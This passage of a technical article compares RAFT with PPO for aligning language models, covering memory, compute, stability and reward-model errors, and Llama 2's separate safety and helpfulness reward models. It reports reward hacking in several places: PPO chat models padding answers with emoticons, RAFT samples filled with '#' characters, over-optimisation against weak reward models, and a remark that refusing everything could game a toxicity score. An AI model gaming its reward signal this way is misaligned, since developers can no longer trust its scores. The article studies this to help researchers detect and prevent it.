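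These failures don't show that PPO had to hold four full models. Hugging Face's *Models*, a page of the TRL documentation as of October 2025, describes TRL's critic as a "value head", a small extra output on the policy rather than a separate network. TRL's PPO already worked this way in 2023, which leaves three full models at most. The reference model can also share some layers with the policy. With LoRA, it needs no weights of its own, because switching off the added matrices restores the model the policy started from. The RAFT paper doesn't state which of these options the PPO runs used, so TRL may have held three large models or only two.

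The difference could explain the errors. Suppose each card held its own 16-bit copy of every model. On a 48 GB A40, a 7B policy and a 13B reward model would take 40 GB, leaving 8 GB for activations and generation. A separate reference model would raise the total to 54 GB, which doesn't fit. On the tutorial's 40 GB A100 cards, a 7B policy and a 7B reward model would take 28 GB, but a separate reference model would raise the total to 42 GB. Full RAFT training takes 112 GB, more than either card holds. LMFlow used DeepSpeed, a library that can split a model's training state across cards. An even split over eight cards would put 14 GB on each.

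The reward model doesn't always need its own weights either. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an experimental option that uses a single base model for the policy, reference model and reward model, with one set of LoRA matrices for the policy and another for the reward model. Its example uses LLaMA-7B and the same LoRA settings as the PPO runs in the RAFT paper. The weights for all three 7B models then take little more than 14 GB in total. So the errors of 2023 reflect how particular libraries arranged their models. RAFT's advantage was that developers could avoid the problem by using ordinary fine-tuning and inference scripts.

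### Training times

On the A40 cards, RAFT took 5 hours with $K=8$, 6.05 hours with $K=16$ and 7.05 hours with $K=32$. The fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours, so RAFT took 19% to 43% less time, depending on $K$. The gap was wider in the Hugging Face tutorial, where RAFT took about 3 hours on the A100 cards and PPO took 8 to 12 hours once the developer had found good settings.

These times are hard to compare because RAFT updated all of the policy's weights, while PPO updated only the LoRA matrices. LoRA reduces the computation needed for each update, but it may change how many updates the model needs, so it isn't clear which method this difference favoured.

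The times also depend on when each run counted as finished. RAFT's stopping rule covers three iterations, or about 49,000 generated answers with $K=8$ and about 197,000 with $K=32$, so some of the extra time at $K=32$ may have been used to confirm that the reward had stopped rising. A PPO iteration involves a different amount of work, so a similar rule could stop the two methods at quite different points.

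The biggest problem with the running-time comparison is that the tutorial's PPO script generated answers one at a time on each GPU, whereas RAFT generated them in large batches. GPUs work most efficiently when they process many answers in parallel. In the first version of their paper, Dong and colleagues reported that PPO's estimates of the KL penalty became unstable when they tried batched generation. They suspected a temporary software fault and declined to compare training times because the comparison could be unfair.

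TRL's PPO was also sensitive to other changes in generation. It estimates the KL penalty from the probabilities of the sampled tokens, and the estimate is only right if the tokens come from the policy's own distribution. When the tutorial's developer set a minimum length to force longer answers, nearly half of the KL estimates turned negative. The basic RAFT loop makes no such estimate, so a developer can change the sampling method freely. This is an advantage for RAFT, but it doesn't mean that PPO has to generate slowly.

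### The cost of discarded answers

RAFT uses less computation for training than PPO but more for generation. With $K=32$, the reward model scores 65,536 answers in each iteration, and the developer discards 63,488 of them, or 97%. A larger reward model makes scoring slower even when it fits in memory, because a 13B model does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token as a 7B one.

Dong and colleagues' defence of this trade is that generating an answer is cheaper than training on it. In the first version of the paper they measured cost as

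$$\text{cost}=1\times\text{forward}+2\times\text{backward},$$

where a forward pass runs text through the model and a backward pass computes the gradients. Their example is a batch of 64 prompts with one answer each, on which the model trains for four epochs. The cost is $64+64\times4\times2=576$, and only 64 of that is generation. Memory points the same way. According to the tutorial, LMFlow could process about five times as many answers at once when generating as when training.

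In the film-review experiment, the compute for an iteration with one epoch of training is $1{,}280+256\times2=1{,}792$, compared with 3,840 for training on every answer. RAFT's reward rose much faster than PPO's for the same compute, but it did not end up higher. When Dong and colleagues limited the rise in perplexity to 5%, PPO reached an average reward of 1.03 and RAFT reached 0.43.

The chat experiments kept a much smaller share of the answers, so the formula gives a different picture. With two epochs of training on 2,048 answers, a RAFT iteration costs the following:

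| | Generation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K=8$ | 16,384 | 8,192 | 24,576 |
| $K=16$ | 32,768 | 8,192 | 40,960 |
| $K=32$ | 65,536 | 8,192 | 73,728 |

By this measure, a PPO update on 2,048 answers comes to 6,144 with one epoch or 18,432 with four; Dong and colleagues tried both. A RAFT iteration with $K=32$ is therefore equivalent to 4 to 12 PPO updates. RAFT could finish sooner only if it needed far fewer iterations than PPO needs updates, or if it generated answers much more efficiently.

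The training times don't follow the formula closely. By the formula, an iteration with $K=32$ should take three times as long as one with $K=8$, but the whole run took only 1.4 times as long. Going from 8 to 16 answers per prompt added 1.05 hours, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.00 hours, although the second increase adds twice as many answers. This is probably because the runs needed different numbers of iterations and larger batches used the GPUs more efficiently.

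The formula is also crude, and its errors bias the comparison in opposite directions. It leaves out the forward pass that precedes every backward pass in training, as well as the reward model, the critic and the reference model, so it underestimates the computation needed for training and for PPO. It also counts writing an answer as a single forward pass, but a language model writes one token at a time, so an answer of 128 tokens takes about 128 steps in sequence. Together these steps need roughly as much arithmetic as one pass over the whole text, but generation takes longer than the formula suggests because the steps can't run in parallel and the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

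RAFT samples many answers to each prompt, but only during training. Suppose training takes ten iterations with $K=32$, or 655,360 answers in all. A system that used best-of-32 to serve users would generate 31 extra answers to every question, exceeding that total after about 21,000 questions. The trained model is therefore more efficient for any widely used system, provided that its single answers are nearly as good as the best of 32.

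### Faster generation since 2023

Fast generation is no longer an advantage of RAFT over PPO, though Dong and colleagues listed it as one. OpenRLHF, an open library for RLHF, runs PPO's sampling on vLLM, an engine that generates many answers in parallel and manages GPU memory efficiently. After each update, the library copies the new weights into the engine, so PPO still samples from the current policy.

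Generation takes most of the time in RLHF training. OpenRLHF's developers put its share at 80% in their documentation as of May 2026. In an April 2025 post on the vLLM blog, they put it at up to 90% for models that write long chains of reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. Answers in the 2023 chat experiments had at most 128 tokens, so generation's share may have been different there.

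These shares limit how much PPO gains from faster generation. If generation takes 80% of the time and a new engine makes it four times as fast, the whole run takes 40% as long as before. No generation engine can make the run more than five times as fast. RAFT benefits more because it spends nearly all of its time on generation. With the same time per answer and $K=32$, generation would take about 99% of a RAFT run, and the same engine would make the run almost four times as fast.

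The share of time spent on generation also limits how much time RAFT saves by training on so few answers. GRPO, a critic-free method, samples $K$ answers to each prompt like RAFT but trains on all of them. If generation takes 80% of GRPO's running time, RAFT can save at most the other 20%. For long reasoning answers, where generation takes 90%, it can save at most 10%. The saving would become large only if engines made generation so fast that training took most of the time again. Both methods gain from prefix caching, in which the engine processes a prompt once and reuses the result for all $K$ answers.

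The memory gap has narrowed as well. Removing the critic cuts PPO's total in the table above from 244 GB to 132 GB. OpenRLHF also lets developers switch off the KL penalty, which removes the reference model and leaves 118 GB. Tasks where a program checks the answers need no reward model either, so the total is 112 GB, the same as for RAFT.

Developers who want a full critic can use OpenRLHF's shared mode, which runs the policy, critic, reference model, reward model and vLLM on the same GPUs and lets idle parts "sleep" to free memory for the others. This gives PPO much of the memory saving that RAFT got from running its stages separately. The library's example command trains an 8B policy with an 8B reward model on eight GPUs, and its documentation recommends the shared mode for eight A100 cards with 80 GB each. Those cards have 640 GB in total, compared with 384 GB for the eight A40s of 2023,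 so better hardware accounts for part of the change.

Smaller machines may be enough for PPO. A copy of OpenRLHF's feature table on ecosyste.ms lists full PPO training of a 7B model on four RTX 4090 cards. The cards have 96 GB in total, less than the 112 GB that the policy alone needs by the arithmetic above, so some of the data would have to sit in the computer's main memory, which is slower to reach. The claim is the developers' own, and the table gives no training times.

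OpenRLHF can also use some GPUs to generate new answers while others update the policy. Its developers report the highest throughput in this mode but warn that it can make training less stable, because some answers come from a slightly older policy. RAFT also trains on answers from a slightly older policy after the first update of each iteration.

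## Stability, tuning and errors in the reward model

Dong and colleagues describe RAFT as more stable than PPO. This could mean that it has fewer settings to tune, that training runs more smoothly, or that a faulty reward model does less harm. Each claim needs separate evidence, because training can run smoothly and still produce a model whose answers people dislike.

### Settings to tune

*RAFT* lists three settings for its method: the number of prompts per iteration, the share of answers kept and the sampling temperature. A developer also has to choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and the stopping rule. The table below gives a fuller comparison for the chat experiments in the journal version.

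| Setting | RAFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per iteration | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Answers per prompt | 8, 16 or 32 | 1 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ or $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Epochs per iteration | 2 | 1 or 4 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0, with tests up to 0.1 | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 |
| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | none | 0.2 |
| Discount factor | none | 1 |
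| GAE parameter | none | 0.95 |

The last two settings belong to PPO's critic. The discount factor sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones, and at 1 they count equally. The GAE parameter sets how much the advantage estimate relies on observed rewards and how much on the critic's predictions.

PPO has more settings than RAFT, but Dong and colleagues searched over only the learning rate, the number of epochs and the KL coefficient. Trying every combination would take 12 runs. For RAFT, they varied the number of answers and the temperature. The difference in how much tuning the two methods needed is therefore smaller than it appears from the table.

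PPO and RAFT differ more in how much harm a bad setting does. A revision of the RAFT paper, between the first version and the journal version, describes how hard it was to set PPO's KL coefficient. Without a penalty, the estimated KL divergence reached about 400 by the time the reward peaked. A divergence of that size would subtract 0.4 points from the reward at $\beta=0.001$ and 4 points at $\beta=0.01$. PPO improved on the starting model by only about 0.7 points, so setting $\beta$ ten times too high could make the penalty larger than the whole gain. Dong and colleagues ran each of these two values three times, for up to 20 hours a run, and chose 0.001. They kept the first learning rate they tried for RAFT.

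A good value of $\beta$ doesn't carry over well between tasks. The KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so longer answers tend to incur a larger penalty, and the right $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. In the journal version, the search for PPO covered values from 0.01 to 0.1, well above the value chosen in the revision, although both versions used LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF. PPO also needed a baseline subtracted from its rewards, a step that usually makes its training steadier and that RAFT doesn't need.

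### Runs that failed

In the revision's chat experiments, RAFT converged in every run with the chosen settings, whether it updated all the weights or used LoRA. PPO sometimes failed. In some runs, the reward suddenly collapsed and the model repeated the same strings or stopped answering. In others, the model earned a high reward for answers full of repeated emoticons. Dong and colleagues restarted the failed runs and averaged PPO's results over three successful ones.

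This makes PPO look better than it would to a developer whose only training run went badly. But we can't tell from the comparison how much less reliable PPO was, because the paper doesn't give the number of failures. The failures weren't inevitable, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained much larger chat models with PPO. Some may have come from the TRL library or from settings the search didn't cover.

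RAFT should still train more smoothly than PPO, because it only raises the probability of answers that the model has recently given and has no critic whose mistakes can feed into the next update. Smooth training can hide problems, though. Later RAFT runs produced less varied answers, and Meta found that its Llama 2 chat model forgot some skills between rounds of rejection sampling.

### Reward and perplexity

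A method could also count as stable if it raises the reward without damaging the model's ordinary language. Dong and colleagues measured this damage with perplexity. The revised paper's HH-RLHF results include a RAFT run with LoRA, which is a fairer comparison with PPO because PPO also used LoRA.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 2.781 | 3.031 | 0.414 | 62.3 |
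| PPO with LoRA | 3.448 | 3.828 | 0.354 | 55.5 |
| RAFT with LoRA | 3.444 | 3.156 | 0.389 | 69.0 |
| RAFT, full fine-tuning | 3.458 | 3.125 | 0.390 | 70.1 |

The rewards are almost equal, but perplexity rose by 26% with PPO and by only 4% with RAFT and LoRA. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of how varied the wording is, also fell less with RAFT. Each row shows the best model from several runs, so the table doesn't show what a typical run would give. Low perplexity means that the model still predicts the reference text well, which doesn't guarantee good answers.

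The journal version plots reward against perplexity as training proceeds. Here Dong and colleagues concede that PPO may do better when the developer wants to change the model only slightly, which may be the case for a developer who already has a good chat model.

The test in the journal version suggests that RAFT's optional KL penalty does not help in this case. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average reward by about 5%, from 2.143 to 2.029, while perplexity, a measure of fluency, barely changed. This fits how RAFT uses the penalty, which only affects the choice among answers the model has already written. PPO's penalty, by contrast, acts on the size and direction of every update. In RAFT, the learning rate and the number of iterations probably do more to limit how far the model moves.

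### The film-review test

The results for completing film reviews changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, PPO earned more than twice RAFT's reward when Dong and colleagues limited the rise in perplexity to 5%.

The revision repeated the task and found the opposite. Both methods reached nearly the same reward, 0.783 for PPO and 0.781 for RAFT, but perplexity rose 14% with PPO, from 10.56 to 12, and only 2% with RAFT, to 10.75. The PPO model would have failed the first version's 5% limit. The journal version omits the film-review results, so someone who read only that version would not know that PPO had once done better.

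The learning rate may explain much of RAFT's advantage in perplexity. In the revision, RAFT used a lower learning rate than PPO. When Dong and colleagues trained RAFT at PPO's higher rate, its perplexity became worse than PPO's. They also tried more than ten times to train PPO at RAFT's lower rate, but it never converged. They blame the noisy signals that PPO learns from, which made a higher rate necessary. If they are right, RAFT preserves fluency because it can learn at a lower rate, not because the method itself protects fluency.

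A higher reward wasn't always better on this task. After reading samples, Dong and colleagues judged that models with a reward of about 0.8 wrote the best reviews. Models with a reward above 1.5 produced phrases such as "The acting is great" regardless of the prompt. Even the models they selected sometimes ignored the prompt. One test review calls a film "absolutely HORRENDOUS", and the RAFT model continued it by calling the scenery, acting and story perfect. The sentiment classifier rewards this continuation because it measures only how positive the text sounds.

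### Random errors in the scores

To test how the methods cope with a faulty reward model, Dong and colleagues added artificial noise to the scores in three ways:

- They added random noise with no bias in either direction.
- They gave the noise an average that depended on the prompt, so that the reward model overrated or underrated every answer to it.
- They gave the noise an average that depended on both the prompt and the answer.

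RAFT (with $K=32$) and PPO were both trained on noisy reward scores, and their progress was measured by the original reward without the noise. PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, and when the noise was biased, it converged to a different model. RAFT's curves stayed closer to the run without noise, and it did particularly well when the bias depended only on the prompt.

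To see why, write the noisy score of answer $j$ to prompt $i$ as

$$s_{ij}=r_{ij}+c_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the original reward, $c_i$ is an offset shared by all answers to the prompt, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is separate noise for each answer. In a local ranking, $c_i$ cancels. PPO sampled only one answer per prompt in these experiments. If the offset was large and positive, PPO made that answer more likely even if it was poor. The critic can correct for an offset only if it learns to predict it from the prompt.

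The benefit comes from comparing several answers to the same prompt, which methods other than RAFT also do. Critic-free methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average score, which also removes $c_i$.

The separate noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ doesn't cancel, and it can push a worse answer to the top. We can estimate the damage by assuming that both the rewards and the noise follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tau$. If $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the true reward of the selected answer exceeds the average by

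$$m_K\,\sigma\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

Without noise in the reward model, choosing the best of $K$ answers raises the average reward by $1.42\sigma$ for $K=8$ and $2.07\sigma$ for $K=32$. If the noise varies as much as the rewards do, the gain for $K=32$ falls to $1.46\sigma$, so even this much noise does only about as much harm as cutting the number of answers from 32 to 8. The selected answers are still much better than average, which is how Dong and colleagues explain RAFT's tolerance of noise.

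This result may not hold in other settings. Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) found RAFT more sensitive to noise than RLOO, a critic-free method. Random noise is also easier to handle than the errors of a real reward model. Errors unrelated to the wording tend to average out over thousands of prompts, so the model has no pattern to learn. Real reward models make consistent mistakes, such as giving extra points to long answers. RAFT then repeatedly selects long answers, and the model learns to write them.

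### Weak reward models

A second experiment in the journal version tested errors of this more realistic kind. Dong and colleagues trained two weak reward models, one based on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and one based on GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. They ran RAFT, with $K=16$, and PPO against each. Throughout training, they also scored the answers with their stronger 3B reward model, which neither method used for training, as a proxy for true quality.

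Both RAFT and PPO over-optimised. The scores from the weak and stronger reward models rose together at first, but then the stronger model's score fell while the weak model's score kept rising or levelled off. With the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on both scores, but its stronger-model score then dropped sharply. With the GPT-Neo reward model, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later decline was much smaller.

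RAFT made better use of a poor reward model for a while, but it still over-optimised. A developer would benefit from the higher peak only by stopping training near it, and can't locate it exactly from the poor reward model's score.

The stronger reward model's score typically began to fall when the weak model's score began to rise more slowly or oscillate around a fixed level. With a weak reward model, RAFT's rule of waiting for three iterations of oscillation before stopping would therefore prolong training while quality was falling. Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early, which requires another measure of quality, such as a separate reward model or human ratings.

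The experiment probably understates over-optimisation as well. The stronger model agreed with people on only about 76% of held-out comparisons. If it shared a bias with the weak models, both scores would rise as the answers got worse, and the over-optimisation would not appear in the graph.

### Emoticons and hash marks

The revision's chat experiments used a 2.7B reward model that picked the preferred answer in only 68% of held-out comparisons. During RAFT training, reward rose with answer length, which suggested to Dong and colleagues that the reward model favoured detail. In some PPO runs, the chat model visibly exploited the reward model, earning the same reward by filling its answers with ":):)" or ";);)".

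Dong and colleagues detected repetitive answers by measuring the share of distinct word pairs at every iteration. If an answer ends with the same emoticon 40 times, the repetition adds dozens of word pairs but only one or two new ones, so the share falls sharply. When it dropped suddenly in a PPO run, they treated the run as a failure and started again. They also varied the maximum length of PPO's answers at random, because a fixed length made the reward model easier to exploit.

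RAFT's samples had a similar fault, with strings of repeated "#" characters. This was easy to fix because RAFT collects its training answers before it updates the model. Dong and colleagues deleted the repeated characters from the kept answers, then ran SFT on the cleaned text. They also truncated any answer in which the model went on to write the user's next message, as they did for PPO.

They argue that such cleaning is hard to add to PPO, where generation and training are closely linked. This is true of editing the text, because PPO trains on the exact tokens the policy sampled. But a developer could discourage the same behaviour in PPO by lowering the reward for any answer with a long run of repeated characters. With either method, the developer first has to notice the pattern.

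Monitoring for a fall in diversity would also miss a slower change. In the table above, RAFT's average answer grew from 62 tokens to 70, while the share of distinct word pairs fell only slightly. The longer answers may have been more useful, or the model may have been exploiting the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Neither the reward nor the diversity measure can be used to tell which explanation is correct.

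### How selection spreads a flaw

Theoretical work on best-of-N helps explain how a small error in the reward model can become a large one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study best-of-N selection from a fixed model. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks a random pair of that model's answers differently from the true preference. They prove that if this error is small, best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate, provided the developer chooses N well.

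Huang and colleagues had earlier judged best-of-N by its average true reward and found that a variant with a penalty on unlikely answers was better in theory. Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is a more natural measure for chat, since people compare answers rather than assign them true scores. They also note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the variant in practice. In both analyses, best-of-N exploits the reward model when N is too large.

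To see why, suppose that 1 in 100 of a model's answers has a flaw that people dislike more than anything else, but that the reward model scores these answers above all others. Suppose too that the reward model ranks the other answers perfectly. It is then wrong on only about 2% of random pairs, a far lower error rate than that of any reward model discussed so far. The table shows what happens as K grows.

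| K | Selected answers with the flaw | How often people prefer the selected answer to a random one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 77% |
| 8 | 8% | 82% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 32 | 28% | 70% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% |

Selection helps a great deal with K = 8, but with K = 64 it is hardly better than picking an answer at random, because nearly half of the selected answers have the flaw. The reward model's average accuracy is the same in every row.

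RAFT worsens the problem by repeating the selection. If the trained model reproduced the kept answers exactly, two rounds with $K=8$ would equal best-of-64, because each of the eight new answers would itself be the best of eight. Three rounds would equal best-of-512, and over 99% of the answers would have the flaw. Real training imitates the kept answers less exactly, so the flaw would spread more slowly. Still, a small $K$ alone doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because the number of rounds also matters.

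Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that penalises answers the original model was unlikely to give, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as N grows. Their proofs assume that the answers come from a fixed model and that the reward model is accurate on them. RAFT's first round changes the policy, so the reward model may be less accurate on the new answers, and the guarantee no longer applies directly.

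In the same example, someone who read 50 random samples from the original model would have about a 40% chance of seeing the flaw. Selection with $K=8$ makes the flaw about eight times as common, so someone who read 50 of the kept answers would have a 98% chance. RAFT lets the developer read these answers before the model trains on them, so a quick look at each round's data can catch a new exploit early.

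Filtering only works if the reader can recognise the flaw. A row of emoticons is easy to spot, but a false claim in a confident tone may look like a good answer, and so may a slightly overlong reply. The people who labelled the original comparisons probably missed the same flaws. Filtering can remove known faults from the data, but it doesn't reveal the reward model's other errors.

### Choosing a reward model

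The other approach is to start with a better reward model. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model tested averaged 84%, but it scored only 66% on precise instructions such as answering without a particular letter.

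In one experiment, each of 113 reward models chose the best of 16 answers from the same language model, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This is encouraging for RAFT, which selects answers in the same way.

The benchmark was a weaker guide to PPO training. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced chat models of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results, mainly because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts than PPO used.

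Neither experiment tested RAFT, which has something in common with both. Like best-of-16, it selects among sampled answers, but it also trains the policy repeatedly, so the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model was accurate. A reward model's high benchmark score is therefore better evidence of its accuracy in the first round than in the fifth. The original RAFT chat experiments also had a possible mismatch between the policy and the reward models, since the policy was LLaMA-7B and the reward models came from Open-LLaMA, a separately trained reproduction of LLaMA.

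One part of the benchmark tests a weakness that matters especially for RAFT. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the reward model strongly favours one of them for no reason. Even a slight preference can skew RAFT's training, because RAFT keeps the top-ranked answer however small its lead. Suppose a model names each of the seven colours equally often, and the reward model scores "red" slightly higher than the rest. With $K=8$, at least one of the eight answers will be "red" 71% of the time, and RAFT will keep it. If the model imitated the kept answers perfectly, it would answer "red" 71% of the time after one round, instead of 14%, and almost always after two. A method that weights answers by their rewards can give a small difference less influence.

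For PPO, Malik and colleagues suggest that developers apply the training recipe of the highest-scoring reward model to their own model, rather than simply download that reward model. The same precaution seems sensible for RAFT, at least until someone tests how its later rounds depend on the match between policy and reward model.

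## Using safety and helpfulness reward models

RAFT ranks answers by a single score, so a developer who wants a chat model to be both helpful and safe needs that score to reflect both aims. Dong and colleagues did this by training one reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. For its Llama 2-Chat models in 2023, Meta instead trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used a rule to decide which score to use.

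### Removing toxic language

The first version of *RAFT* includes a simpler test aimed only at safety. Dong and colleagues tried to reduce the toxicity of text written by two small GPT-Neo language models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They prompted the models with the first 10 to 15 tokens of snippets from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, and the models wrote up to 30 more tokens. The reward was the raw score for the label "neutral" from a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa.

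They used only snippets with a toxicity score above 0.3, because a harmless opening usually leads to harmless continuations, and picking the best of those would teach the model little. They then measured toxicity on 500 prompts from a different dataset, again with a RoBERTa classifier.

| Average toxicity | Original model | After RAFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.1677 | 0.1236 | 0.1210 |
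| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.1982 | 0.1043 | 0.1075 |

Both methods reduced toxicity by about a quarter in the smaller model and by nearly half in the larger one. Scores varied widely between continuations, giving each average a standard error of about 0.01. That is several times the gap between RAFT and PPO, so the test doesn't favour either method.

Dong and colleagues found that a high reward in training didn't always mean low toxicity on the new prompts, so they also relied on human judgement when selecting the models. The test didn't measure the quality of the continuations, so a model that followed every toxic opening with something bland would have done well. A chat model could also score well on toxicity by refusing every request, so developers need to reward helpfulness too.

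### Two aims in one score

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples in which its helpfulness and safety reward models disagree. Both models give scores between 0 and 1. An explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. The averages are 0.595 and 0.575, which are too close to distinguish an answer that might help a fraudster from a refusal to help one.

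A single score can hide the same trade-off during training. If mean helpfulness rises by 0.3 between two rounds and mean safety falls by 0.2, the average of the two rises by 0.05, and the developer sees only a small improvement.

With a single reward model, the relative weight of helpfulness and safety also depends on the training data. The version of Anthropic's data that Touvron and colleagues used had 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons, a ratio of almost three to one. A developer who trains on all of them accepts that ratio without deciding how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

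A single reward model is also harder to train because people tend to prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous and dislike one when it is harmless. The model therefore has to distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones as well as judge the answers. Touvron and colleagues suggest that this tension can hinder a single reward model's learning, and that training two models makes the task easier.

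### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, then chose between two answers from different versions of the model. For the safety data, they wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, chose the safer of the two, and recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of these pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in the other 18%. Touvron and colleagues left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

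For the helpfulness model, they added a margin to the usual comparison loss, so the preferred answer had to outscore the other by more when the annotator had called it "significantly better" than when the two were close. For the safety model, they added a second loss that taught it to classify answers as safe or unsafe as well as rank them. With a cutoff of 0.5, this raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

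The table shows how often each model picked the answer that people preferred, in per cent.

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 |

Each model did best in its own area. The safety model judged helpfulness poorly, but the helpfulness model was less than two points behind on Meta's safety comparisons. The helpfulness model's training mix included some safety data, which probably helped. The gap was wider on pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better, with the safety model wrong 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1%. These figures support using a separate safety model, though one model might still have done both jobs acceptably.

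### Combining the scores

The rule for combining the two scores is

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s(x,y)<0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers. On these prompts only safety counts. On all others, helpfulness counts unless the answer looks clearly unsafe.

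Touvron and colleagues state this rule for PPO. For rejection sampling, they say only that they scored answers with the best reward model available at the time, but the rule could work for either method. For PPO, they also rescaled the combined scores to make training more stable. Rescaling preserves the scores' order, so it wouldn't affect which answer RAFT keeps.

One prompt in the paper asks for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, and we can use it to see how much the choice of rule matters. The four answers below come from four versions of the model, trained with increasing amounts of safety data, but we can treat them as four samples for one RAFT prompt. Answers A and B contain insulting jokes. Answer C declines to be offensive but offers some gentler jokes, and D declines and gives only general advice about humour. The threshold rule rejects answers with a safety score below 0.15, then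 keeps the most helpful of the rest.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Threshold of 0.15 | Llama 2 rule, tagged prompt | Llama 2 rule, untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.350 | rejected | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.420 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.695 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.675 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| **Kept** | | | **C** | **B** | **D** | **B** |

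Averaging selects C, arguably the best answer, and so does any weight on safety between about 20% and 70%. But the result depends on the scale. Reward models produce unbounded scores, which Meta mapped to the range 0 to 1 with the $\sigma$ function. If we average the scores before that step, D has a slightly higher average than C (1.19 against 1.12), because differences near 0 and 1 become larger on the unbounded scale.

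The threshold rule picks B, which barely clears 0.15 on safety and has the highest helpfulness score of the candidates that pass. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would change the choice to C. Llama 2's rule picks D if the prompt is tagged and B otherwise. On tagged prompts it ignores helpfulness, so a gain of 0.03 in safety outweighs a loss of 0.07 in helpfulness.

On untagged prompts, the rule also ranks safety scores against helpfulness scores, although they measure different things. If one answer has a safety score of 0.10 and another is a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.04, the rule compares those two numbers and ranks the unsafe answer higher. Rejecting every answer below the safety threshold before ranking the rest would prevent this.

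### Rejection sampling for Llama 2-Chat

Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained five successive versions of the model with RLHF. They used only rejection sampling through the fourth version, then applied PPO on top of a model trained by rejection sampling. Each round of rejection sampling worked much like an iteration of RAFT.

Meta kept updating its reward models, whereas the RAFT experiments used a single fixed one. Each week annotators compared answers from recent versions of the chat model, and Meta retrained the reward models on the results. This keeps a reward model accurate on the kind of answers the policy now gives, which the fixed model could not do. It also requires a steady supply of human labels, which makes the process less simple than RAFT.

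Meta sampled answers only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the selected answers. Touvron and colleagues left studying the effect of this for future work, so the paper doesn't compare these models with small models trained on their own samples.

Training also changed the best sampling temperature. For a model that had been through RLHF, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest maximum reward among 10 to 100 samples, compared with the 0.7 to 1.0 used for RAFT. This is probably because training had made the model's answers more alike, so finding a better one required more randomness.

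Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on samples from the previous one. The scores kept improving, but the third version had become worse at some things, such as writing poems with rhyming lines. A skill can disappear this way if few of the selected answers use it. According to the paper, each version also started from the base model, so the skill didn't carry over automatically.

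From then on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training set. Touvron and colleagues report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, though they give no figures. The fix takes little extra work because the old answers are already saved. It suits RAFT equally well, though old answers can also bring back faults the model has since lost.

### What people thought of the results

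To measure safety, Touvron and colleagues had people rate answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 meant a safety violation, and 3 meant the answer was safe but not helpful. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it was a violation.

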